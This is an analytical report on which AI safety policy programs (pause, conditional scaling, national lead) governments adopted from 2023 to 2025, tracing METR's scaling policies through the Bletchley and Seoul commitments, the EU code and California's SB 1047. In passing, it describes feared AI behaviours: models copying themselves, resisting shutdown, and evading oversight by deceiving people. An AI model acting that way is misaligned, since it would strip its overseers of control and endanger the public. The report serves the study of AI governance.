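# Which AI safety policy program governments adopted, 2023–2025

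## What were the three programs, and what counts as a government adopting one?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A small number of companies build them, and they have made each generation more capable largely through scaling, which means training bigger models on more data with more computing power. Some of the researchers and executives doing this work, and some outside scientists and campaigners, fear that a future model could contribute to a catastrophe. A terrorist might use one to make a biological weapon, or a hostile state might use one to cripple another country's infrastructure. Developers might also lose control of a model that could copy itself and resist attempts to shut it down. In 2023 nobody had built the models they feared, which left room to disagree about what to do.

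People who shared the fear gave governments three pieces of advice. Some asked for a pause, an immediate and general halt to developing AI beyond some capability. Others proposed conditional scaling, under which development continues unless a model reaches a preset danger level that existing safeguards cannot handle. Others argued for a national lead because they thought the safest course was for their own country, or an alliance of democracies, to stay ahead in AI. All of them talked about safety and some backed more than one program, so it is important to specify who had to stop under each program, when, and on whose decision.

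### The pause

The pause program began with *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter dated 22 March 2023 from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology. The signatories called on all AI labs to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that month, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable" and to include all key actors. They said governments "should step in and institute a moratorium" if the labs could not arrange this quickly.

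The proposed pause was narrower than a ban on AI, and would last at least six months with no fixed end date. *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explains that the institute did not want to halt all AI research or withdraw systems already on the market. It wanted the labs and independent experts to spend the six months writing shared, externally audited safety protocols that would make any system following them "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The letter contains no procedure for deciding when someone has met this demanding standard.

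The signatories also asked for measures that don't involve a pause: new regulators for AI, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks on synthetic content, an auditing system, liability for harm, and public funding for safety research. A government could adopt all of these while companies went on training larger models. It should not count as having adopted a pause, because it would have followed most of the letter but rejected its main demand.

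Yoshua Bengio, one of the most prominent AI researchers, signed the letter on 29 March, according to Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (2023). The forum announcement *FLI open letter* lists the computer scientist Stuart Russell, Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak as signatories. By September the institute counted more than 30,000 signatures, according to its *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023).

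Some people who wanted a halt thought the letter was too weak. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had written about the dangers of advanced AI for two decades, declined to sign it. He wrote in TIME that a six-month moratorium would be better than none, but that the letter understated the danger and asked for too little to solve it. He thought the danger would begin when AI became smarter than people, and that a lab might cross a critical line without noticing. From its first week, the pause camp included both people who wanted time to write rules and people who wanted development to stop until further notice.

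The six months ended without a pause. In the institute's *Six Month Pause Expiry Press Release with Signatories* (2023), its executive director, Anthony Aguirre, complained that companies conceded the potential need for a pause yet were "unable or unwilling to say when or even how" one might happen. The institute's Statement on Superintelligence, from autumn 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities. The prohibition would last until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers could proceed safely and controllably. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* described the signatories as the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. The proposal still counts as a pause here, since it would apply now and to everyone. But it sets the line at a level of AI that nobody had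 reached, rather than at a product already on sale as the 2023 letter did, and it includes explicit conditions for lifting the ban.

### Conditional scaling

In September 2023, as the six months were expiring, METR published *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, a plan that companies could adopt without stopping work. METR, then called ARC Evals, tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. A responsible scaling policy "specifies what level of AI capabilities an AI developer is prepared to handle safely" with its current protections. It also sets out when continuing to deploy models, or make them more capable, would be too dangerous until the protections improve. Such a policy is one kind of safety framework, a company's published document on how it tests for severe risks and what it does when it finds them.

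METR listed five components of a good policy:

- Limits: which specific observations about dangerous capabilities would show that further scaling is, or may well be, unsafe.
- Protections: which present safeguards the company needs in order to contain catastrophic risks.
- Evaluation: how the company will catch early warning signs promptly.
- Response: whether the company is prepared to pause if a model passes the limits and it cannot improve its protections quickly, and to treat any dangerous model with enough caution.
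- Accountability: how outsiders can check that the company keeps its word, criticise the policy, and see that nobody rewrites it in a hurry or out of sight.

Later official texts call these limits thresholds, meaning levels of capability or risk, set in advance, that trigger extra safeguards or a stop. The response component is a halt clause, the part of a commitment or law that bars a company from developing or deploying a model if safeguards are insufficient. Without the halt clause, the policy is only a testing program, in which the company measures its model, publishes the result and continues regardless.

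Suppose tests find that a model could walk a would-be terrorist through the laboratory steps for making a bioweapon. METR's best guess was that the developer would then need two safeguards. It would have to ensure that no user, inside or outside the company, could get this help from the model. It would also need security good enough to stop anyone from stealing the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because a thief could remove the restrictions. With both safeguards in place, the developer could keep selling access. If it could not prevent misuse, it would have to keep the model out of service, even internally. If it could not protect the weights, it would have to secure them as well as it could and build no more models of that kind until its security improved.

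METR applied the same reasoning to models that could acquire resources, copy themselves and adapt to obstacles without human help. A company might respond by confining such a model to extremely secure settings or by pausing development. For more extreme capabilities, such as automating AI research, adequate protection might require scientific advances whose timing can't be predicted. In that case, a policy might commit the company to an indefinite pause.

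METR also allowed that a company might in some scenarios exceed its own limits if it believed that other developers' scaling posed unacceptable risks and it had exhausted other remedies, including intensive lobbying for regulation. The company would have to tell its employees, its board and the state authorities that its scaling was no longer safe. METR included this exception so that cautious companies would not drop out while reckless ones continued. But the exception also gives a company a stated reason to set aside the halt clause when it is under competitive pressure, which is when the clause matters most.

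METR said that it designed the policies as a first step that safety-minded labs could take by themselves, and that it did not intend them "as a substitute for regulation, now or in the future". It hoped that a few companies would adopt policies, outsiders would compare and criticise them, and regulators would later draw on the experience, probably setting stricter standards than companies would choose. In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, Paul Christiano, whom METR credited with much of the idea, also did not regard voluntary policies as a replacement for law, though he thought they could reduce risk and make a pause more likely where companies failed to put protections in place fast enough.

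### Is conditional scaling a kind of pause?

METR hoped to appeal both to people who feared catastrophe and to people who thought that fear premature. Development would halt if tests found danger and continue if they did not. That autumn, an Anthropic researcher who had helped draft the company's own policy went further and called such policies "pauses done right".

The case for the slogan is stronger than it sounds. Anyone who wants a pause rather than a permanent stop must have some condition in mind for ending it. A scaling policy that includes that condition will produce the pause when the time comes. Companies and governments will also agree to it more readily, since it asks them to give up possible future gains, while an immediate halt costs them money now. It also gives officials something definite to enact. The researcher sympathised with people who had no condition for resuming,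 but thought a full stop unrealistic for the time being. He or she suggested that the best way to achieve even that was a scaling policy with thresholds that no company could meet.

Those who wanted an immediate halt were not persuaded, and some were furious. Connor Leahy, of the AI company Conjecture, and Gabe accused much of the AI safety community of lying. They wrote that many of its members praised scaling policies in public but privately believed that a saner world would already have stopped all progress toward artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most intellectual work). As a result, they said, listeners told them that theirs was a minority view and that there was an acceptable way to continue. They also said companies were using the policies to "safety-wash scaling".

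The charge of lying is the weakest part of this criticism. A reader replied under Leahy and Gabe's post that someone who wants a $20 minimum wage can honestly campaign for $15 because it can pass, as long as they do not hide their preference. The complaint about political effect is harder to dismiss. A legislator who hears mostly about the compromise may never learn how many of its supporters would have preferred a halt.

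A disagreement about the default underlies the quarrel over candour. Under a pause, training stops until developers give others a reason to let it restart, while conditional scaling lets training continue unless a test result gives a reason to stop. The difference would be much smaller with perfect tests, but METR itself called the science of testing for catastrophic risks very new and could not promise measures that would reliably catch early warning signs. A test can show that a dangerous ability is there, but if it finds nothing, the testers may only have failed to draw the ability out. For a related reason, Simeon Campos argued in *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* that the name "responsible scaling" is misleading if nobody can rule out even a 1% risk of extinction. He proposed "Voluntary Safety Commitments" instead. The programs also differ in who lifts the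 halt, since a company that stops under its own policy decides for itself when to resume, with its rivals still at work.

On 26 October 2023, METR edited the post after readers worried that it seemed to present conditional pauses as a good substitute for an immediate pause, even if the world could achieve one "globally and reliably". The edited version no longer describes the policies as a "pragmatic middle ground", a phrase Leahy and Gabe had quoted.

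"Pauses done right" is best read as a prediction that companies will set the thresholds low enough, that the tests will work, and that someone will honour the halt clause. That may come true in a given case. But an official text that provides for a halt if a future model fails a test counts as conditional scaling, and only a text that stops development now, whatever the tests find, counts as a pause. Otherwise any law with a halt clause would count as adopting a pause, even though pause advocates think it far too weak.

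### National lead, for safety or for dominance

Advocates of a national lead worry more about who else might develop advanced AI first than about the pace of their own companies. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked at OpenAI on controlling future superhuman systems, released the book-length manuscript *Situational Awareness* on 4 June 2024. Kannegieter (2024), in a critical review for Lawfare, thought its forecast of artificial general intelligence as soon as 2027 rested on assumptions that needed more scrutiny. The manuscript's geopolitical case, in the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, consists of two arguments.

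One of Aschenbrenner's arguments concerns military power. He argues that superintelligence would compress decades of weapons research into a few years. He compares the resulting advantage to the Gulf War of 1991, when a coalition with a technological lead of perhaps 20 to 30 years destroyed one of the world's largest armies in a 100-hour ground war and lost 292 of its own troops. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive, even against an enemy with nuclear weapons, and concludes that "the United States must win".

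The other argument is that a long lead gives the country in front time to slow down for safety. The transition from human-level AI to something far beyond it may be very dangerous, and the leader may need to slow down partway, for example by delaying six months to gain more assurance of safety, or by moving much of its computing power from making models stronger to making them controllable. It could "cash in" part of a two-year lead this way, but would not dare to with a lead of only two months. The Future of Life Institute had also requested a six-month pause, but here the leader would pause alone, at a later stage, and only if it were far enough ahead. *Situational Awareness* dismisses a treaty at the outset as too unstable, because a country that cheated could pull decisively ahead within months. It places the deal with China later, once the United States is clearly going to win. The United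 States would then offer non-interference and a share in the benefits in exchange for a regime of safety norms and non-proliferation.

In October 2024, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a coalition version in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He took its name, the "entente strategy", from a forthcoming RAND paper. A group of democracies would seek "a clear advantage (even just a temporary one)" in AI by securing its supply chain, scaling quickly, and blocking or delaying adversaries' access to chips and the equipment that makes them. The group would use AI to gain robust military superiority, and offer the benefits of AI to countries that supported its efforts to promote democracy. In this part of the essay, Amodei justifies the strategy as a way for democracy to survive against AI-equipped autocracies, and does not argue that a lead would allow more time for caution.

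Amodei made that argument six months later, in an April 2025 essay on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI models. He wrote that export controls on chips could create a "security buffer". Democracies with a lead of one or two years might use some of it to understand their models before building the most powerful ones. But in a note to that passage, he was "quite skeptical" that companies would slow down even within the democracies, given the money at stake. He thought it barely possible if truly compelling evidence of danger emerged.

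That note points to the weakness in the safety argument. A lead allows more caution only if the leader slows down, and every month of delay brings the rival closer. Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, rejected the whole strategy in *The AGI Entente Delusion*, arguing that it ran against the United States' own security interests. He reported that others in the same circles privately called it "hegemony" or "crush China". Those remarks are hearsay, but the published texts are also ambiguous about the strategy's aim. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* cites the term "decisive strategic advantage", which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined as a lead large enough for complete world domination. Advocates of racing usually avoid the term, but Aschenbrenner's claims about military power come close to it.

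Export controls, better lab security and domestic data centres serve both a government that wants time for safety and one that wants to dominate, so adopting them doesn't show which aim a government has. A strategy aimed at safety also provides for using the lead to slow down, specifying who would order a slowdown, on what evidence and for how long. A government whose strategy lacks such a provision has adopted the aim of staying ahead without the safety argument for it. Even Anthropic, in a 2026 paper on American leadership, presented a lead of 12 to 24 months as enormously advantageous in itself, and added that it would help efforts to engage Chinese experts on AI safety.

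National lead and conditional scaling can go together. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei asked for both mandatory third-party tests of powerful models, with government power to block a release, and a coalition of democracies that denies chips to its adversaries. But a government can also require tests without seeking a lead, or the reverse. Tegmark's division of people in AI safety into two camps, one of which wants to "race to superintelligence safely", is therefore too coarse for reading official documents.

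### Five degrees of uptake

Uptake means that a program appears in a government's official acts, whether in a passing phrase or in a law with penalties. The five-step scale used here to grade the strength of uptake is a working tool with no official standing.

1. Mention in an official statement. A minister's speech or a summit declaration endorses the idea, and nobody has to do anything.
2. Company pledge brokered by governments. Companies make a public promise at a government's invitation, as they did in the Seoul commitments of 2024. METR mentions an earlier case, which the White House announced in 2023, in which several companies promised to test their models for self-replication. A company that breaks such a pledge risks its reputation and little else.
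3. Official strategy. A government adopts the aim as its own and directs its agencies to pursue it. The next government can drop it.
4. Binding law. A statute or regulation creates duties that companies or officials must obey.
5. Enforced law. An authority has applied those duties in a real case.

The steps rank legal force, which is only a rough guide to effect, because a well-funded strategy can change more than a statute that nobody applies. Some programs can also reach the higher steps more easily than others. A government can pursue a national lead through its own budgets and trade policy without asking any company to stop work, but a pause needs either a law or the agreement of every serious developer. If national lead reaches a higher step, some of the difference may be due to what it requires rather than how well anyone argued for it.

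Adoption depends on how much of the program a text includes, as well as on the text's legal force. For example, a law might require companies to publish their safety frameworks but leave them free to release whatever they like. Such a law would make part of the accountability component of conditional scaling legally binding, but not the halt clause.

A government's use of a program's vocabulary is weak evidence that it adopted the program. When METR published its plan in September 2023, it could already point to two political statements that discussed responsible scaling: a speech by Michelle Donelan, the British science secretary, and a press release from a California state senator. METR was then still hoping that more than one developer would have a reasonably strong policy within a few months, and it warned that people might mean different things by the phrase. Donelan's speech belongs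 on the lowest step of adoption because it didn't require any company to run tests, let alone stop development.

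## How did conditional scaling enter government texts?

In July 2023, two months before METR published its plan, the Biden administration brokered safety promises from seven leading AI companies. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists eight commitments. The first is red-teaming, in which staff and outside experts attack a model to find out what harm it could do. The companies agreed to check whether their models could help with biological, chemical and radiological weapons or with cyberattacks, and whether a model could copy itself. They also agreed to guard unreleased weights as core intellectual property, reward outsiders who reported flaws, and publish their models' limitations and safety test results. The other commitments ranged from watermarking synthetic images to supporting early cancer detection. Promises about particular models applied only to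 models more powerful than any then on the market, so they did not cover GPT-4.

Eight more companies joined in September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). The July text doesn't specify which test result would make a model too dangerous to release, and the companies didn't promise to stop if they found such a result. A company could discover that its new model helped amateurs make a nerve agent, report the finding, release the model anyway, and still have kept all eight promises. The White House wrote in the preamble that companies have a duty to make products safe before releasing them, but it didn't say how to judge whether a product was safe. On the scale of uptake, this was the second step, a company pledge, and it covered only testing and reporting. The White House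 called it a first step toward binding obligations, and the companies intended to keep to it until regulation on the same issues came into force.

### Britain asks the companies for their policies

The missing parts appeared that autumn in Britain, where the government was preparing to host an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. The UK Parliament's *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023), a ministerial statement of 19 September, set out five objectives for the summit, one of which was to discuss what measures individual companies should take. It also named Paul Christiano among the advisers to the government's AI taskforce. That same month Michelle Donelan, the science and technology secretary, asked leading companies to publish their safety policies.

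The request covered nine areas, the first of which was "responsible capability scaling." Companies were already using the idea. Anthropic had adopted a responsible scaling policy and credited METR, then called ARC Evals, with originating the framework that inspired it.

On 27 October the UK government released the companies' answers with its own paper, *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023). Its announcement, *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies* (2023), named Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, and a companion page to the paper also lists Inflection. According to the announcement, capability scaling meant that companies would decide in advance which risks to monitor, whom to notify, and at what level of dangerous capability they would slow or pause their work until they had better safeguards.

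The paper covers the same nine areas. Six match commitments that many leading companies had made in July. Two more concern misuse after release and dangerous material in training data. Capability scaling comes first, and the government divided it into seven practices:

1. Assess risks before developing or deploying a model, and keep monitoring it afterwards. The assessment should include unlikely but severe harms, and should also take account of the model's potential benefits.
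2. Set risk thresholds in advance, with observations specific enough for several observers with the same information to agree on whether a model has reached one. Companies could add lower "buffer" thresholds, so that they act before reaching the most worrying level.
3. Commit in advance to particular safeguards at each threshold, and take the next step only with those safeguards in place. Then assess the residual risk, meaning whatever danger remains. Tell the government when a model reaches a threshold, and again before deploying it.
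4. Fit the safeguards to each stage, from training and internal use to public release and open-sourcing, which a company cannot undo. Try small or reversible deployments first.
5. Prepare to pause training, or to cut back access to a released model, if it reaches a threshold before the agreed safeguards are ready.
6. Share details of risk assessments and safeguards with governments and other AI companies.
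7. Make people inside the company answerable, for example through board approval and named individuals for key decisions, and let outsiders verify that the company follows its policy.

The third practice contains the halt clause, under which a company doesn't proceed without the agreed safeguards. The fifth makes a halt easier to carry out. A company that has sold a model to thousands of businesses would lose a great deal by withdrawing it, so it has a motive to decide that the model hasn't reached the threshold. The government suggested warning customers that access might shrink and drawing up contingency plans, which would reduce that loss.

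The paper warned that a predefined set of tests was unlikely to detect every identified risk reliably, and suggested that companies also consider expert forecasts and unexpected behaviour in exploratory work. This extra evidence partly addresses the worry that a model may pass only because testers failed to elicit a dangerous ability. But the more a company relies on judgment, the harder it is for observers to agree that a model has reached a threshold.

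None of this was binding. The UK government called its paper "a potential menu" for a very small number of companies and told readers not to treat it as "government policy that must be enacted". The paper let companies decide which practices suited them and acknowledged that some might prove infeasible or undesirable. In the University of Cambridge's *The AI Summit was a promising start*, a researcher nevertheless described it as a 42-point outline of best practice that companies "should be following". Although the paper includes all five of METR's components in some form, it belongs on the lowest step of uptake.

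### What governments agreed at Bletchley

Twenty-eight countries, including China and the United States, and the European Union endorsed the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). They recognised that the most capable models could cause serious or even catastrophic harm. They assigned developers a particularly strong responsibility for safety and encouraged them to be open about how they planned to measure, monitor and mitigate dangerous capabilities. The declaration is a very weak endorsement of conditional scaling. It contains no thresholds and no commitment to stop, so a developer could do everything in it without deciding what would be too dangerous.

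Donelan chaired a summit session on how companies should scale responsibly. *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), the UK government's notes on the roundtables, reports that the session found company policies were "just the baseline" and did not replace government standards and regulation. The session also concluded that better policies were needed within months, but debate continued over how far companies should scale at all. The notes on a separate session about loss of control mention a possible pause in some aspects of frontier development. Britain published these notes as chair of the summit and stated that they were not its own policy.

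The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) reports that participants also welcomed the October paper and pressed all frontier developers to publish policies. Some of the ideas they put off to later summits were stricter than anything in that paper. One was that governments might presume models dangerous until proven safe, either for the current generation or once a model reached a capability threshold. A model that reached the threshold would then stay off the market until its developer gave a reason to release it, which would reverse the default in METR's plan. Several participants also thought that voluntary commitments would eventually need a legal footing.

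A smaller group of countries and companies agreed at Bletchley on government-led testing of new models before release. According to the UK government's *Safety Testing Chair's Statement of Session Outcomes* (2023), they recognised an increasing role for governments in making sure outside evaluations happened, and planned to work towards shared testing methods and eventually shared standards. Such testing could give governments their own evidence about a model's abilities, which they would need if they were ever to judge for themselves whether it had crossed a threshold.

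On 9 November, Donelan told the House of Commons that she had been advocating responsible capability scaling, which she called "a kind of smoke alarm for AI developers" (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Summit*, 2023). The comparison fits the testing better than the halt clause, because a smoke alarm warns people of danger but they still have to act on the warning.

Matt Rodda, replying for the Labour opposition, objected that every commitment was voluntary. He asked how the government would compel a new company to join, and what would happen if an existing one stopped cooperating. Donelan replied that a law would take about a year, while the next models would arrive within six months. She added that ministers needed to understand the risks better before writing rules into law. She did not say what would happen if a company stopped cooperating. When Greg Clark, the Conservative chair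 of the science committee, pressed her on legislation, she accepted that the government would "eventually have to legislate".

### The Seoul commitments, paragraph by paragraph

The halt clause went from an option to a commitment on 21 May 2024, the first day of the AI Seoul Summit, when the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Nine of the signatories listed in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) were American: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, xAI, IBM and Inflection AI. The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Samsung Electronics and Naver from South Korea, Zhipu.ai from China, and the Technology Innovation Institute and G42 from the United Arab Emirates.

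The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records an enlarged list of companies on 7 February 2025. MLex (2025) identified the added companies as Nvidia, Magic and two Chinese companies, MiniMax and 01.AI, which brought the total to 20. Twelve companies had published safety frameworks by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

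The full text is in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in AGORA, an archive of AI governance documents. The companies promised to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks before the next summit, in France. They also affirmed eight existing practices, which match, in order, the eight White House commitments of July 2023. The Seoul text in effect adds conditional scaling to that list, in eight numbered paragraphs.

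Under Paragraph I, companies assess a model's risks before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training. They consider what the model can do, where people will use it and how well the safeguards work. They should also consider results from independent evaluators and governments, again as appropriate.

Under paragraph II, each company sets thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. It monitors how close its models are to those thresholds, explains how it chose them, and gives examples of intolerable situations. It should set the thresholds with input from "trusted actors", including its home government as appropriate, and align them with any relevant international agreements that government has joined. Under paragraph III, the company explains how it will choose and apply safeguards, including security for unreleased weights, to stay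 within the thresholds.

Under the halt clause in Paragraph IV, companies set out what they will do if a model's risks reach a threshold, including processes to continue developing and deploying it only if they assess that the residual risk would stay below that threshold. In the extreme, they commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if safeguards cannot keep the risks below the thresholds.

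Paragraph V commits companies to keep investing in their ability to carry out the first four paragraphs, and to contribute to emerging standards and science. Paragraph VI requires internal governance, with assigned roles and enough resources. Paragraph VII calls for public transparency, except where it would increase risk or reveal commercially sensitive information out of proportion to the benefit to society. Companies should still share more detail privately with trusted actors. Paragraph VIII, the last, calls on companies to explain "how, if at all" outsiders help assess their risks, frameworks and compliance, so a company that involved no outsiders could comply by saying so.

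Suppose a company finds, shortly before release, that its new model could guide a novice through making a pathogen. Its framework treats this as intolerable without strong safeguards. The company adds filters and monitoring, estimates the remaining risk, and compares it with the framework's threshold. No outsider has to agree with the estimate. If the company judges the risk low enough, it may release the model. Otherwise, unless it can add better safeguards, it must hold the model back and stop developing it.

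The promise not to develop a dangerous model is harder to keep than the promise not to deploy one, because a company that first tests a finished model can still decline to release it but has already built it. The British paper had recommended assessments before development because thieves could steal a model even if its developer never released it. At Seoul, the companies committed to testing before and during training only where they considered it appropriate.

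The commitments therefore belong on the second step of uptake, with the White House pledge, though they contain much more of the program. Two governments announced them, but neither enacted them, and AGORA classifies them as a private-sector proposal. In the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), leaders of ten countries and the European Union "note" the commitments but "welcome" a statement of intent on safety science in the next paragraph.

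In the UK government's announcement, Bengio praised the companies' promise to halt dangerous models but said that regulation would obviously have to accompany it. Computer Weekly asked Donelan's department when it would push for mandatory commitments, and the department replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves" (*AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*, 2024).

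### What changed between METR's plan and Seoul

The main provisions line up as follows.

| | METR, September 2023 | UK government paper, October 2023 | Seoul commitments, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What marks the danger level | Specific observations about dangerous capabilities | Risk thresholds linked to dangerous capabilities, with testable observations | Thresholds for "intolerable" risk, which may rest on capabilities, risk estimates, safeguards or context |
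| Who sets it | The developer, open to outside criticism | The company, in consultation with outsiders including governments | The company, with input from trusted actors |
| Who judges whether a model has reached it | The developer, in a way that outsiders can check | The company, using observations on which several observers would agree | The company, which considers outside evaluations as appropriate |
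| Safeguards | Those necessary to contain catastrophic risks | Specific safeguards chosen in advance for each threshold | An explanation of how the company will choose and apply safeguards |
| If safeguards fall short | Pause further capability improvements until they improve | Proceed only with agreed safeguards; prepare to pause or reduce access | Continue only if the company assesses residual risk as below the threshold; in the extreme, do not develop or deploy |
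| Changing the policy | No rushed or opaque changes | Refine thresholds and evaluations as the science improves | Approaches may evolve, with public reasons |

The companies at Seoul kept the basic sequence, in which reaching a preset danger level leads to a halt. The British government had added most of the operational detail, such as buffer thresholds, reversible deployments and two separate notices to government. The companies accepted little of that detail, but they made a public promise, whereas the British paper had only offered options, and they set a date for publishing their frameworks.

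The Seoul text is stricter than METR's plan in one respect, because it has no exception for a company that fears its rivals' scaling. But it allows companies to revise their approach as the science develops if they publish their reasons, so a company under pressure could raise its threshold without needing an emergency exception.

The Seoul wording loosened the meaning of a threshold. METR based its limits on what a test might show, while a Seoul threshold can be a level of risk that remains after safeguards. There is a good argument for this, since a dangerous ability causes no harm if nobody can steal or misuse the model. But outsiders can repeat a capability test more easily than they can check an estimate of remaining risk, and under the Seoul wording a company's confidence in its safeguards can help decide whether its model has reached the threshold. The signatories accepted that it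 "should be possible to assess" whether a model has breached a threshold, but they didn't say who should be able to do so.

METR had also let developers set their own limits, but the companies at Seoul loosened the checks on how developers use that power. METR wanted outsiders to be able to verify that a developer kept its word, and the British government suggested using observations that different observers would agree on. Under the Seoul text, companies need only consider outside evaluations and need not follow their home governments' input on thresholds. The two governments that announced the promise gained no power to decide that a model had reached a threshold or to order a halt.

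The phrase "in the extreme" is also ambiguous. It may mean that the halt is the most drastic response available, to be used whenever safeguards cannot keep the risk below the threshold. It may also mean that the halt applies only in extreme cases, which would let a company argue that its own case was not extreme enough. The condition at the end of the sentence supports the first, stricter reading, since it makes the halt depend only on whether safeguards work. But the two governments paraphrased the clause in their announcement as applying in "the most extreme circumstances".

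### The thresholds governments said they would work on

On 22 May, the day after the companies' announcement, ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the European Union issued the Seoul Ministerial Statement, recognising their role in establishing frameworks for managing the risks of frontier AI. They planned to work with companies, civil society and academics to identify the thresholds at which those risks would be severe without appropriate safeguards. They said a model could pose such risks if it could meaningfully help non-state groups seeking chemical or biological weapons, or if it could evade human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission.

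The ministers wrote that they "plan to collaborate", with the "ambition" of developing proposals for consideration before the summit in France. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* makes this sound firmer than it was, with countries "agreeing for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds". The ministers' statement is at the lowest level of uptake, below the companies' pledge of the previous day.

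The ministers were also working on a different kind of threshold, for severe risk. Donelan explained in the same announcement that countries would work together to set the levels at which risks became severe, while companies would set the levels of risk beyond which they would not release their models. A government would know where to look if a model was found to pose a severe risk without safeguards, but the ministers did not say that anyone would then have to stop. They left companies to decide which risks were intolerable, and therefore when to stop.

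Paragraph II of the company commitments could have connected the two efforts. If governments had turned their shared thresholds into an international agreement, companies based in the participating countries would have had to fit their own thresholds to it to keep their published commitments. This would not have covered every company that signed. Zhipu.ai, which had promised to set thresholds and respect them, is based in China. China had joined the Bletchley Declaration and took part in the Seoul discussions, but it is not among the 27 countries on the ministerial statement, which set out the plan to define shared thresholds.

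## Did conditional scaling become binding law?

The Seoul halt clause was voluntary. To make it binding, a legislature had to decide whether developers must publish a safety framework, set thresholds, and stop if their safeguards fall short, and who could enforce these duties. Between 2024 and 2026, the European Union, South Korea and three American states passed laws covering frontier AI, while China issued official guidance. These laws and guidelines differ most on the duty to stop.

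### The European Union put the halt in a voluntary code

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates many kinds of AI, from hiring software to chatbots. It places special duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which in practice means frontier AI. The Act presumes that a model carries this risk if its developer used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train it, and the European Commission can designate other models.

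Article 55 requires these developers to test their models, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, according to ALLAI's policy analysis *GPAI Code of Practice* (2025). The Act doesn't require developers to publish a safety framework or set danger thresholds, and it doesn't name a point at which they must stop. A duty to "mitigate" a risk might imply holding back a model that nobody can make safe, but a company could argue otherwise.

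The Commission appointed independent experts to write a code of practice with the missing detail. Yoshua Bengio, who had signed the pause letter two years earlier, chaired one of the working groups behind its Safety and Security chapter. That chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*) sets out a procedure that follows METR's plan closely. A company that signs the code writes a safety framework, defining measurable tiers of risk and criteria for which risks it will accept. It then assesses its model against those criteria and goes ahead with development, release or use only if the risks are acceptable. Otherwise, it must act before proceeding, for example by adding safeguards and reassessing the model, or by withholding or recalling it.

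The company still decides how much risk is acceptable, as it did under the Seoul commitments. But CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, points out that the company must set its criteria in advance, which should prevent it from relaxing them when a release is near. The code is weaker on publication. Companies send their frameworks to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, but they publish only a summary, and only where this is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks.

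Signing the code is voluntary. The European Commission (2025) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. A company that refuses must still comply with Article 55 and show the Commission another way of doing so, which need not include a halt clause.

The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026, a year after they took effect. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The power to restrict or remove models matters more for conditional scaling than the fines do, because it lets a public authority overrule a company that considers its own model safe enough. However, it concerns models on the market, and the Commission has no comparable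 power to halt a training run. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

Shortly before these powers began, the European Parliament and Council of the European Union amended the Act through the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). It postponed the rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in recruitment and credit scoring, from August 2026 to December 2027. For AI built into regulated products, the new date is August 2028. The amendment did not change the dates for frontier models with systemic risk, and it expanded the AI Office's enforcement role, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes.

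### California's first bill let a court stop a release

California came closer than the EU to putting a halt clause directly into a statute. In August 2024, the California Legislature passed State Senator Scott Wiener's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024). The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million of computing power to train, and some expensive modified versions of them.

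Before training such a model, a developer would have had to write a safety protocol, publish a redacted copy, and build the ability to shut the model down completely. The protocol had to describe how the developer would test the model for danger and under what conditions it would shut it down. From 2026, the developer would also have had to hire an independent auditor every year.

The halt clause barred a developer from releasing a model if there was an "unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm. Critical harms included mass casualties from a biological weapon and at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The developer also could not use the model internally, except for training, evaluation and legal compliance. A company could therefore still have finished training a dangerous model and continued to study it.

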